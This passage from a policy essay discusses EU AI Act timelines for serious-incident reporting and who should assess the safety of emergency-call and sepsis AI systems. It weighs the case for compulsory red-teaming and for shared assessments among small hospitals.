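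It is less clear when the reporting duty takes practical effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but the Omnibus has since changed the timetable. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date and does not postpone Article 73, which sets out the reporting duty. However, the rules that make a system high-risk start only in December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices, and many older systems are exempt for longer.

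The most plausible reading is that Article 73 is formally in force but will have little effect on these systems before the later dates. A provider should get legal advice before relying on that reading. A service can avoid the uncertainty by putting the same deadlines in its contract now.

### Who should judge whether the system is safe?

The provider generally knows the system best. It has the training data, can run thousands of tests, and can fix the faults it finds, whereas an outside assessor may spend weeks learning how the system works. The EU AI Act leaves the assessment of emergency call software to the provider. But the provider profits from a favourable result, and its test methods may favour the product. Epic, for example, reported much better performance for its first sepsis model than outside researchers in Michigan found.

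Deployers know the local patients, staff and equipment, and have to live with the consequences. The updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta, and neither the provider nor a national assessor could have worked them out without local data. But many hospitals have nobody who can examine a model, and a manager who has already paid for one may be reluctant to reject it.

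A sector regulator can decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not purely a technical question. It can also compare incidents across sites and order a system to be withdrawn. The main objection to relying on a regulator is its limited capacity. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in setting up national supervision and assessment as a reason for postponing the Act's rules. A regulator that has to approve every update could leave a known fault in service for months while it examines the repair.

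Accredited third parties are independent and have experience with many products. They can keep test data secret from developers and reuse what they learn. However, the provider usually pays them, so an assessor who rejects too many products may lose business. There may also be too few assessors. The Omnibus lists the types of system for which the EU can designate assessors, and the only Annex III uses on that list are biometric. A law that required outside assessment of emergency call software would first have to extend the list.

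A regulator is best placed to set the acceptable miss rate, an independent assessor to test whether the product meets it, and the deployer to check that the result holds locally. The provider would still supply most of the evidence but would not have the final say on its own product. This arrangement costs more than self-assessment, and it makes the most sense where an error could kill someone before staff notice it.

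### Should red-teaming be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory red-teaming can point out that a supplier has little commercial reason to search hard for faults that would delay a sale. If one supplier pays for a six-week exercise and its competitor does not, the competitor can charge less and launch earlier. A legal duty would remove that advantage. The EU already requires adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models and simulated attacks on large financial firms, so it is hard to justify exempting a system that sorts emergency calls on the grounds that less is at stake.

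Opponents reply that nobody has defined the duty well enough to enforce it. Majumdar and colleagues note that AI red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria. A supplier could satisfy a vague law by spending a day testing its product with offensive prompts, then advertise it as red-teamed. Compulsory exercises could also take the few testers who understand both AI and emergency medicine away from services that would perhaps have used them better.

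A narrower duty would answer much of this objection. The law could require the provider to test scenarios for each hazard that could kill someone, track and fix the faults found, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend, and give the buyer a full report. It should not require the team to find a minimum number of faults, since that would reward reporting trivial ones.

Small hospitals and local agencies have the best argument against any uniform requirement. A call centre that handles one cardiac arrest a week would take almost six years to collect the 299 cases needed to rule out a miss rate of 1%. It may have only one technician, who also looks after the phones. If the law required every deployer to do a full assessment, such a centre might have to give up software that would help its patients.

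Under the Omnibus, some small companies can meet parts of the quality management rules in a simpler way, and the Commission must pay particular attention to local public authorities in its guidelines. The simpler rules help small suppliers, but they don't provide the staff a small hospital needs to run a test.

Hospitals that use the same product could save effort by sharing one independent assessment. Suppose a full assessment takes 120 working days. If 30 small hospitals each commissioned their own, the total would be 3,600 days. One shared assessment, plus eight days of local checks at each hospital, would take 360. The local checks could cover what the shared assessment cannot settle, including the alert threshold, the connection to patient records, staff responses and the fallback. A regulator or national health service could pay for the shared assessment and publish the results, so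 that hospitals do not have to rely on the supplier's summary.
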